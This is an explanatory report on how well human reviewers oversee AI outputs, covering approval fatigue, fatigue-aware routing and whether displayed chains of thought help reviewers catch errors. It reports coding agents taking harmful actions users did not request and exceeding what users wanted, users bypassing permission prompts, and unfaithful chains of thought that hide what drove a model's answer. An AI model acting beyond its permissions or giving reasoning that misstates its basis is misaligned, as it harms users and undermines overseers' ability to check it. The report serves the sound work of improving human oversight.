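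The experiment can't isolate the effect of habit, because a tester who has answered 50 requests has also worked longer and seen more harmless commands. The vigilance decrement and the prevalence effect may therefore both contribute. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which gave them less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing permission requests with its classifier. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a company would need strong evidence of its own before relying on this kind of approval.

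Many users avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions. The study also found that people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

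Claude Code's requests depended on the type of action, not on a confidence score, so users saw a long series of commands that were nearly all safe. The shop's reviewers, however, change about 30% of the answers they see at a threshold of 0.85. If the model improved until they had to change only 3%, the shop would have the same problem as Anthropic unless it lowered its threshold.

### Attention after a visible failure

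People can also check too little without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers two rounds of three Python tasks and a coding agent that wrote the code. In each round, one task's code was correct, another's had a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect, and the third's had a defect that made the checks fail. Each programmer got the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

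The programmers resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference may be time spent fixing the code. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish the two groups of tasks, so wearable sensors look unpromising as a way to detect lapses.

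Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful, above all on the next task. Overall it made no difference. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it. But when the silent defect came immediately after the failure, they resolved 12 of 24, and when a correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. (The 40% implies 14 successes in those 35 tasks, not 13, so one of the counts is probably off by one.)

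These results don't establish that a failure sharpens attention for a single task. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. The explanation also doesn't account for why those six did so much worse than the participants who got the silent defect before the visible failure in each round, who resolved 39%. The 39% isn't a clean baseline either, because by the second round everyone had already seen a failure. Chance probably explains part of the gap.

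If the effect is real, the shop has another reason to avoid a queue of mostly correct answers. In a well-mixed queue, 48% of wrong outputs come directly after another wrong output at a threshold of 0.70, compared with 21% at 0.95.

### Routing cases according to fatigue

An escalation system could also allow for fatigue when it decides which cases to send. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called FALCON, and described it in April in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. It assumes that a person's accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. If *n* is the number of cases the person has handled in the session, accuracy during the warm-up is

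*w*₀ + (*w*ₚ − *w*₀) × (*n*/*a*)²

and after it

*w*ₘ + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₘ) / (1 + exp[*k*(*n* − *b*)])

Here *w*₀ is the starting accuracy, *w*ₚ the peak and *w*ₘ the minimum. Accuracy peaks at case *a*, the decline is half complete at case *b*, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first five cases, then drops to 85% by about the 38th and 71% by the 75th.

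FALCON assigns each new case to the person or the model based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled. It learns to do this by trial and error over many simulated sessions. Each correct decision earns a reward, and a penalty grows if the person gets too many or too few cases. For example, to leave about 40% of cases to the model, the researchers set limits of 55% and 65% on the person's share. A hard case might go to the person early in a session, while a similar one near the end might stay with the model.

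Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. Its accuracy, averaged over every possible division of work between person and model, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best of four methods that ignore fatigue. On the everyday objects, when FALCON was trained on the simulated person's particular fatigue pattern, its lead was 0.8 points if the person stayed accurate and 5.0 points if the person tired quickly.

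The tests used simulated experts instead of people. These experts made mistakes at random, so they were no more likely to fail on hard cases than on easy ones. Their simulated fatigue rose by the same amount with every case and fell only between sessions. They also labelled each image themselves, whereas the shop's reviewers check an existing answer.

The researchers ran one simulation with a measured fatigue curve, taken from a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which the share of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 cases. FALCON again did best. But that fall cuts the odds of success by about 45%, while the results of the much larger English study are consistent with a cut of at most about 11% over the same number of cases. FALCON's 0.8-point lead with consistently accurate experts suggests that it would help little if real reviewers tire as little as the English readers.

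The shop would need its own curve before using such a system. It could use cases with known answers to plot the catch rate against the number of cases since the reviewer's last break. Mou and Wynn's method doesn't need an assumed curve because it tracks each reviewer's recent results.

### Which remedies work

Limits on session length are common, but the evidence for them is weak. Some rules require a break every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening and every 20 to 30 minutes in baggage screening. Yet the baggage study in the table above found no benefit from stopping after 20 minutes. In English breast screening, readers went back to calling more women in for tests after a break of at least 20 minutes, without finding more cancers. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, saw a similar rise in seven readers'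 first ten cases after a break of more than an hour. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues now recommend letting experts work without interruption for as long as they choose. That seems a reasonable default for the shop too, provided reviewers can stop when they want to.

Changing the order of cases hasn't helped either. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) designed a randomised trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening*, in which the two readers of each batch went through it in opposite orders, so they wouldn't both be tired for the same cases. The trial included more than a million women and found no effect. For people who oversee AI agents, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose task rotation and training to recognise fatigue, but test neither.

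The obvious remedy for time pressure is more time per case, and the patent study is good evidence that time matters. The shop can provide it by lowering the threshold when the queue is long, instead of asking reviewers to speed up. Forcing people to wait before they answer is less promising. Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a delay reduced the prevalence effect, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a delay didn't remove it.

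Becker and colleagues list several other failed attempts to reduce the prevalence effect. One was to show searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, and another was to split images into two halves that appeared one after the other. Filming people as they searched improved detection in general, but rare targets were still harder to find than common ones.

Making targets more common works better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that one group of researchers tried. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and those bursts also increased false alarms. In an experiment with 102 students, Becker and colleagues got a similar benefit by scattering extra targets through the task, with no significant rise in false alarms. The extra targets helped mainly with real targets that looked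 like them. The shop could do the same with planted wrong answers, which a later section covers. It could also mix cases from different score bands in each reviewer's queue, so that nobody gets a long run of answers that are nearly all correct. Mixing the cases would take almost no extra work, but it is untested.

A second reviewer is expensive, and the evidence that adding one helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more cancers than screening by two people, so test cases may be an alternative to a second reviewer.

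Having two people review each case might leave the shop with fewer errors than having one person review twice as many cases. Suppose two reviewers independently check each of the 2,000 cases at a threshold of 0.85, each catches 75% of the errors, and the shop accepts a correction from either. They would miss 43 of the 680 errors in those cases, leaving 263 errors in all. Using the same 4,000 reviews to check 4,000 cases once, at a threshold of 0.95, left 480. If each reviewer also wrongly overturns 5% of correct answers, the totals rise to 391 and 638. This is the best case for double review, because an answer that fools one reviewer is likely to fool another, and because the catch rate might fall below 75% if each person has twice as many cases.

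Reviewers who approve requests out of habit should get fewer of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier judges each risky action and blocks the dangerous ones. Auto mode asks the user only after repeated blocks or when the agent needs a decision. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the people or their work may explain part of the gap.

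Automatic checks also make mistakes. Anthropic found in tests that an earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

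## Whether a displayed chain of thought helps reviewers judge answers

A chain of thought shown beside the model's answer might help a reviewer find the step that needs checking, or it might just make the answer more convincing. Experiments can separate these effects by showing some people the answer alone and others the answer with an explanation.

### What counts as help

A displayed chain of thought helps if reviewers accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, or reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. The shop's usual reviewers accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

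The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines these two rates:

d′ = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. d′ is unrelated to the catch rate, *d*. A person who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The shop's reviewers have a d′ of 2.49.

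Reviewers can agree with the model more often just by becoming more lenient, so higher agreement doesn't show that a display helps them judge answers. Suppose a new display led the shop's reviewers to accept 98% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones. At a threshold of 0.85, they would agree with the model 76% of the time instead of 70%, but d′, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, would still be 2.49. They would also leave 251 errors in the queue instead of 202.

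People's own impressions are also a poor measure of whether a chain of thought helps them judge answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people whether a model's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. People who saw a chain of thought accepted 86.7% of answers when they found it helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Trust ratings have the same weakness, since a person can trust right and wrong answers equally. Preferences can mislead too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found that the formats people liked best were not the ones that best supported checking.

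A reviewer who can tell that an answer is wrong may still not know the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from a model that is right 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether the model is right. When it's wrong, Avery finds the right class 80% of the time and Blake 50%, so Avery gets 82% of the images right overall and Blake 55%. This matters less when there are only two options, such as approving or refusing a refund, because ruling out one identifies the other.

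### An experiment with chains of thought

Palod and colleagues asked high-school graduates to judge answers they would struggle to check. The problems came from the mathematics, physics and chemistry papers of a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a fixed payment.

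The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer, another also saw R1's full chain of thought, and a third saw a second model's summary of the reasoning. The fourth group saw a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was right, and the fifth saw one argument for the answer and one against it. A third model wrote the text for these last two groups after the answer was fixed. The table's last two columns are derived from the published acceptance rates, assuming that every judgment is independent.

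| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.52 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.74 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.80 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.90 |

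For the chain of thought, for example, *z*(0.75) is 0.67 and *z*(0.54) is 0.10, a difference of 0.57.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by 14.6 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. This suggests that the chain of thought was informative, since an explanation that only persuaded would have raised both. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. That conclusion fits the post-hoc explanation a little better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points.

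They also write that both kinds of text increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their results, this share was highest for people who saw the answer alone, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with the post-hoc explanation, 41.9% with the chain of thought and 40.9% with the two-sided arguments.

The concern about missed errors has a stronger basis. The chain of thought cut the share of right answers that people rejected (the false-overturn rate) from 39.6% to 25.0%, but the share of wrong answers they caught (the catch rate) stayed at 46%. Because they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they could also have caught more errors by being stricter. Under the statistical model behind d′, if they had rejected 39.6% of right answers, like the people who saw no explanation, they would have caught about 62% of wrong ones.

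The sample is too small to establish much of this. d′ was about 0.4 higher with the chain of thought than with the answer alone (95% interval −0.1 to 0.9). It was less than 0.05 higher with the chain of thought than with the two-sided arguments (95% interval about −0.5 to 0.5), so the experiment doesn't show which of these two displays is better. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people per display to reliably detect a true difference of 0.2.

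Palod and colleagues report that people judged answers significantly more accurately with the two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (*p* = 0.032). That result comes from a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. When they compared the same accuracy rates directly, the difference was 7.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

Even if the acceptance rates were exact, the best display would depend on how many answers in the queue are wrong. The table shows how many errors would remain in the shop's queues after review with each of three of the displays.

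| Shown with the answer | Threshold 0.70 (480 of 1,000 wrong) | Threshold 0.85 (680 of 2,000 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 466 | 891 |
| Chain of thought | 389 | 697 |
| Arguments for and against | 393 | 745 |

Reviewers catch more errors with the two-sided arguments but keep more right answers with the chain of thought. The two displays would do equally well in a queue where about half of the answers were wrong, and the chain of thought would do better if fewer were. At a threshold of 0.85, reviewers with these rates would leave more errors than if the shop released all 2,000 answers without review. The shop's staff should do much better, so the comparison between displays matters more than the totals.

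### Results by familiarity with the problem

Before participants saw each answer, they said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table gives the share of answers they judged correctly.

| Shown with the answer | Said they knew the answer | Said they might work it out with longer | Said they couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Chain of thought | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
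| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation, and noticeably worse with a chain of thought or two-sided arguments. People who were unsure did better with any of the explanations. This may be because a long explanation can lead a knowledgeable person to abandon a sound judgment, while someone with no other basis for judging can still learn something from it.

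The first column is weak evidence, because few people claimed to know an answer. The published percentages imply that the 79.2% for the summary comes from only 24 judgments, with a margin of error of about 16 points. But if the pattern is real, it matters for the shop, whose reviewers know the returns policy well. A chain of thought might help them most with unusual requests and hinder them on routine ones.

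### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld argue that a model's explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. A person told only that the maze has a way through has to solve it to check the answer. If the model also draws the path, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, solutions to some hard problems in computer science may take a very long time to find but are quick to check.

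Fok and Weld used 29 earlier results on people who made decisions with a model's advice to check whether explanations help when they let a person verify the answer. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation allowed this, the person and the model together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24 cases, the pair did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well when they saw only the model's answer and confidence. Most of the unsuccessful explanations listed or highlighted the parts of the input that had most influenced the model. A person can learn something about the model from these, but usually can't determine whether the answer is right.

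Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the pattern isn't an independent test. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites better evidence from five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

The chain of thought in the kettle example passes this test because a reviewer can look up the shipping method faster than they can work through the case from the beginning. The post-hoc explanation contains nothing the reviewer can look up. If the carrier has lost the record, no explanation will help much.

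A chain of thought can also let a reviewer confirm a correct answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. A path that crosses a wall is a bad explanation, but the maze may still have another way through. Similarly, if the kettle went by express shipping, the model's reasoning is wrong, but the parcel might still have taken a few extra days and arrived in time for the refund to be valid. The reviewer then has to decide the case without the model's help. Fok and Weld describe such correct answers as right for the wrong reason, and warn that people may reject them because the explanation is flawed.

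On this view, whether the chain of thought accurately describes how the model reached its answer matters little for a single decision. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the kettle arrived in time can use the clue about shipping either way. Critics often object that the description may be inaccurate, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to predict the model's future behavior.

### Sources and original records

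Linking to the original evidence also makes checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links separately. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw a model's answer to every question, and half of the answers were wrong. The d′ values are again calculated from the published rates.

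| Shown with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative d′ values mean people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the changes between rows are more informative than the values themselves. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but their effect on d′ is too uncertain to tell whether they raised or lowered it. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 (95% interval roughly 0.2 to 0.8).

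Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may be because more careful people click more. The sources were also genuine, relevant and mostly accurate, which a model's citations often aren't.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves by including information that disproved the answer. One gave the answer "yes" to the question about Brazil, then listed the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

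An earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), compared explanations with the evidence itself. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, judged whether 20 claims were true. ChatGPT's verdicts on these claims were right 78% of the time. Only the groups that saw its ordinary explanation saw its verdict, so for the others "agreed" means they reached the same verdict without seeing ChatGPT's.

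| Shown with the claim | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |
| Arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |

With so few people, the last four rows are too close to rank. The clearest difference was in time, which averaged 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 minute with the explanation. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% and 74%, but people who saw the explanation missed more of ChatGPT's errors. They were also less accurate than ChatGPT, so they would have done better to accept every verdict.

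These results are a reason for the shop to show the evidence next to the model's reasoning. For the kettle, the screen could show the order's shipping method and the sentence of the returns policy that applies. Ordinary software can copy both from the shop's records, so the reviewer wouldn't depend on the model to quote them correctly.

### Longer explanations and displayed confidence

A chain of thought is often far longer than the answer, and its length can make readers more confident that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had people read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But people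 separated right answers from wrong ones no better with the long explanations (ROC-AUC 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57).

With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had a ROC-AUC of about 0.6, while the models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models' internal scores therefore contained information that was missing from the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in the subset of judgments where an explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence.

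On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly kept the model's answer. On the questions where they changed it, accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. Few of these people had expert knowledge, and the questions ranged up to professional level.

Showing the confidence score may be as useful as showing an explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by asking people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant further improvement on any of the three tasks, even when a person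 wrote them.

However, an escalation system has already used the score to choose the cases, so the score gives the reviewer less information. Its ROC-AUC is 0.88 over all of the shop's outputs, but only 0.68 among the 2,000 that scored below 0.85. The difference between a score of 0.80 and one of 0.40 can still help a reviewer.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A one-sided explanation gives the reviewer no reason to doubt the answer, so some designs also present the case against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one such design, evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against each option without recommending any. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the group that read arguments for both verdicts saw this kind of display. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people also saw the model's answer.

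In both experiments, two-sided arguments made people more sceptical than a one-sided explanation did. In Palod and colleagues' results, acceptance fell by 11 percentage points for wrong answers and 6 for right ones. In Si and colleagues', agreement fell by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and 14 when it was right. People became only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising by 0.10 and 0.02 respectively. Most of the effect therefore looks like greater strictness, which is useful when a queue contains many errors but harmful when most answers are right.

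One difficulty is that a language model can argue for almost anything. One claim in Si and colleagues' test wrongly ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. When ChatGPT argued that the claim was true, it repeated the false ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, and some participants believed it. At other times, the model found no case for the wrong side and conceded the point, which gave readers a useful clue.

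The argument against a right answer can also be empty. Palod and colleagues give an example where the model correctly evaluates an integral. The argument against its answer mostly lists mistakes someone could have made, such as a sign error, without evidence that the model made any of them. In the kettle example, a useful counterargument would be that the parcel may have gone by express and arrived 31 days before the request. A general warning that the delivery estimate may be inaccurate would only make the reviewer nervous.

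Bansal and colleagues tested a design similar to escalation. Their system gave reasons for its preferred answer and, when its confidence was low, for the alternative too. On the beer and book reviews, 7 of the 25 low-confidence answers (28%) were wrong, similar to the 34% in the shop's queue at a threshold of 0.85. The counterarguments made people agree less with the low-confidence answers, as intended, but didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people's judgments. Since 18 of those 25 answers were right, making people doubt all of them more could easily do as much harm as good.

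### Judging before seeing the model's answer

An organisation could delay the explanation instead of changing it. The reviewer would decide the case alone, then see the model's answer and have a chance to reconsider. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through when they would otherwise accept a suggestion automatically.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to reduce over-reliance on AI with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group chose first and then saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation. Another had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation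 immediately.

The designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. People still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have got right alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped more when people enjoyed effortful thinking. A team that introduced this method might find that its most motivated reviewers improved while others complained.

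Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. Palod and colleagues cite a study of advice from language models in which several interventions reduced over-reliance but didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. As with two-sided arguments, people may have become more sceptical of all the advice, whether or not it was right.

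Judging first also takes time, because the reviewer can't use the model's work as a starting point. Suppose it adds two minutes to the shop's five-minute review. At the same wage, each review would cost $1.20 more, adding $2,400 a day across 2,000 reviews. Each error costs $30, so the change would have to prevent 80 more errors a day to pay for itself. If the false-overturn rate stayed the same, the catch rate would have to rise from 80% to about 92%.

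The method could take less of reviewers' time if the system automatically compared the reviewer's decision with the model's. If they matched, the case would close without the reviewer reading the model's chain of thought. If they differed, the reviewer would see the chain of thought and the relevant records before making a final decision. This arrangement is untested, and it would miss cases where the model and the reviewer independently made the same error.

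### From volunteers to trained reviewers

The people in these experiments were mostly online volunteers who received small payments and had little training in the task. The shop's reviewers know the returns policy, see hundreds of similar requests a week and can look up an order. Expertise could make a chain of thought more useful, because an expert is more likely to notice a bad assumption. Expertise could also make the chain of thought unnecessary, as the results for people who already knew the answer suggest. Fok and Weld's comparison includes two tasks that professionals do, fraud detection and the treatment of sepsis, and explanations didn't help in either. But those explanations highlighted influential data and didn't set out a line of reasoning. No good trial has yet randomly given professional reviewers a language model's answers with and without its chain of thought.

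Escalated cases also differ from the questions in these experiments. Palod and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is close to the mix in the shop's queue at a threshold of 0.70, but they didn't select answers for low confidence. Low-confidence cases may be harder for everyone, like the order whose delivery record is lost. But the model's reasoning may also express uncertainty, as it does for the kettle, and give the reviewer an obvious place to start. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

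Many organisations also can't show the full chain of thought, because their provider supplies only a summary. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, d′ with the summary was between d′ with the answer alone and d′ with the chain of thought, though the intervals overlap heavily. The summaries were generated by GPT-4o mini, with instructions to highlight the key events and outcomes in fewer than 250 words. Reviewers might check answers better with a summary that had to list every assumption, since the kettle summary leaves out the one detail the reviewer needs.

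The shop could run the missing experiment on its own queue by showing the chain of thought for a random half of escalated cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80% to 85%, it would need about 900 wrong outputs in each half. At a threshold of 0.85, that would take about 5,300 escalations, or less than three days' work for the reviewers. Most of the work would be in establishing the right answers, because experienced staff would have to determine them without seeing either the model's reasoning or the reviewer's decision.

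## Which errors reviewers find in a chain of thought

A chain of thought helps reviewers only if they notice its faults and work out what each fault means for the answer. This raises three separate questions: can a reader find a faulty step, does a faulty step mean the answer is wrong, and does the text describe what actually led the model to its answer? Three invented cases in which the model approves a refund show how these questions differ.

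A toaster arrived on 3 May, and the customer asked for a refund on 6 June:

> The toaster arrived on 3 May and the request came on 6 June, 24 days later. That is within the 30-day window, so I'll approve it.

The real gap is 34 days, so the approval is wrong. A reviewer will find the mistake if they count the days themselves instead of trusting the model's figure.

A blanket arrived on 10 May, and the customer asked for a refund on 2 June:

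> The blanket arrived on 10 May and the request came on 2 June, 13 days later. That is within the 30-day window, so I'll approve it.

The actual gap is 23 days, so the blanket still qualifies, although the arithmetic is just as bad. A reviewer who rejected the approval because of the faulty step would overturn a correct answer.

A customer wants to return a lamp with a scratched base:

> The lamp arrived 20 days ago, so the request is in time. The scratch in the photograph is slight, so I'll count the lamp as unused and approve the refund.

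The customer's message also claimed that another employee had already agreed to the refund. Suppose the shop deletes that sentence, runs the model again several times, and gets a refusal each time. The claim must have influenced the approval, although the chain of thought doesn't mention it. Researchers call reasoning like this unfaithful, and a reviewer can't detect it just by checking the steps.

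### Why omissions are hard to notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which errors people notice. They showed each of 800 online workers one picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its chain of thought. The researchers had checked the original chains for errors, then edited some to leave out a necessary step, contradict an earlier step or invent a detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then how far they agreed with the verdict.

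The d′ values in the table, calculated from the published rates, measure how well people distinguished each kind of faulty chain from the faultless ones.

| Chain of thought | Participants who reported an error | d′ | Agreement with the verdict (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 15.5% | | 4.21 |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 |

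Omissions are harder for reviewers to notice than contradictions or invented details, because reviewers have to think of what is missing themselves. In the kettle case, the chain of thought included the sentence "I'll assume standard shipping". If the model had made the same assumption without writing it down, reviewers would have been much less likely to notice the problem.

People who missed a fault agreed with the verdict almost as much as people who saw a faultless chain (4.08 compared with 4.21), while those who reported a fault agreed less (3.30). This doesn't prove that missing a fault makes people agree, because people who already agreed with the verdict may have looked less carefully.

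Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains. Some used words such as "might" and "perhaps", some were neutral, and some used phrases such as "without doubt". The share of participants who reported an error was 50.4% with hesitant wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These averages seem to include the faultless chains, because the average for faulty chains alone was about 58%. So some of the drop could be fewer false alarms, although the researchers found that the effect was greatest for omissions. The shop could easily tell its model to avoid phrases like "without doubt", but it would need to check that this didn't also make reviewers doubt more correct answers.

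Omissions were also the most common error in chains the researchers had not edited. They collected chains from six models on 200 situations and had GPT-5.2 classify the errors. Omissions accounted for roughly 56% to 68%, depending on the model. These figures are probably shares of the faulty chains. The paper describes them as shares of all the chains, but that would be inconsistent with its overall error rate of about 23%.

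All of these cases were moral judgments, which often have no agreed answer. Some participants may also have thought a missing step too obvious to state. A refund decision has written rules and an order record, so an experienced reviewer might notice more quickly that the delivery date is missing. The gap between omissions and other faults could therefore be quite different at the shop.

Language models, like people, miss omissions more often than contradictions. When Park and colleagues gave the task to six models, the models found 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. Detection of omissions rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt that asked specifically about omissions raised detection to 90% but also led to false alarms on half of the faultless chains.

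A more specific question might help human reviewers too. The review screen could show "Which facts does this decision depend on that are not in the order record?" instead of "Is the reasoning correct?" No one seems to have tested this on people, and the false alarms from the narrowest prompt are a reason to measure the rates of both caught errors and false alarms before adopting it.

### Formats people like and formats that help

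The same reasoning can appear as continuous text, a plan or a series of smaller questions. Lim, Shin and Hong compared six such formats in the study cited in the previous section. Their 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for planted errors in GPT-5's solutions to short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. The table shows how often they picked the exact step with the error, how often they reported an error in a solution that had none, and which format they liked best overall.

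| Format | What the reader sees | Errors located | False alarms | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | One line of reasoning from start to finish | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Least-to-most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Self-consistency | The reasoning behind the most common of five answers | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | An answer to a prompt that did not ask for reasoning | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
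| Plan-and-solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Buffer of thoughts | A general template, then its use on the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plan-and-solve was the most popular format, but participants found far fewer errors in it than in plain text. They chose least-to-most more often than any other format as the best for critical evaluation, although it had the highest rate of false alarms.

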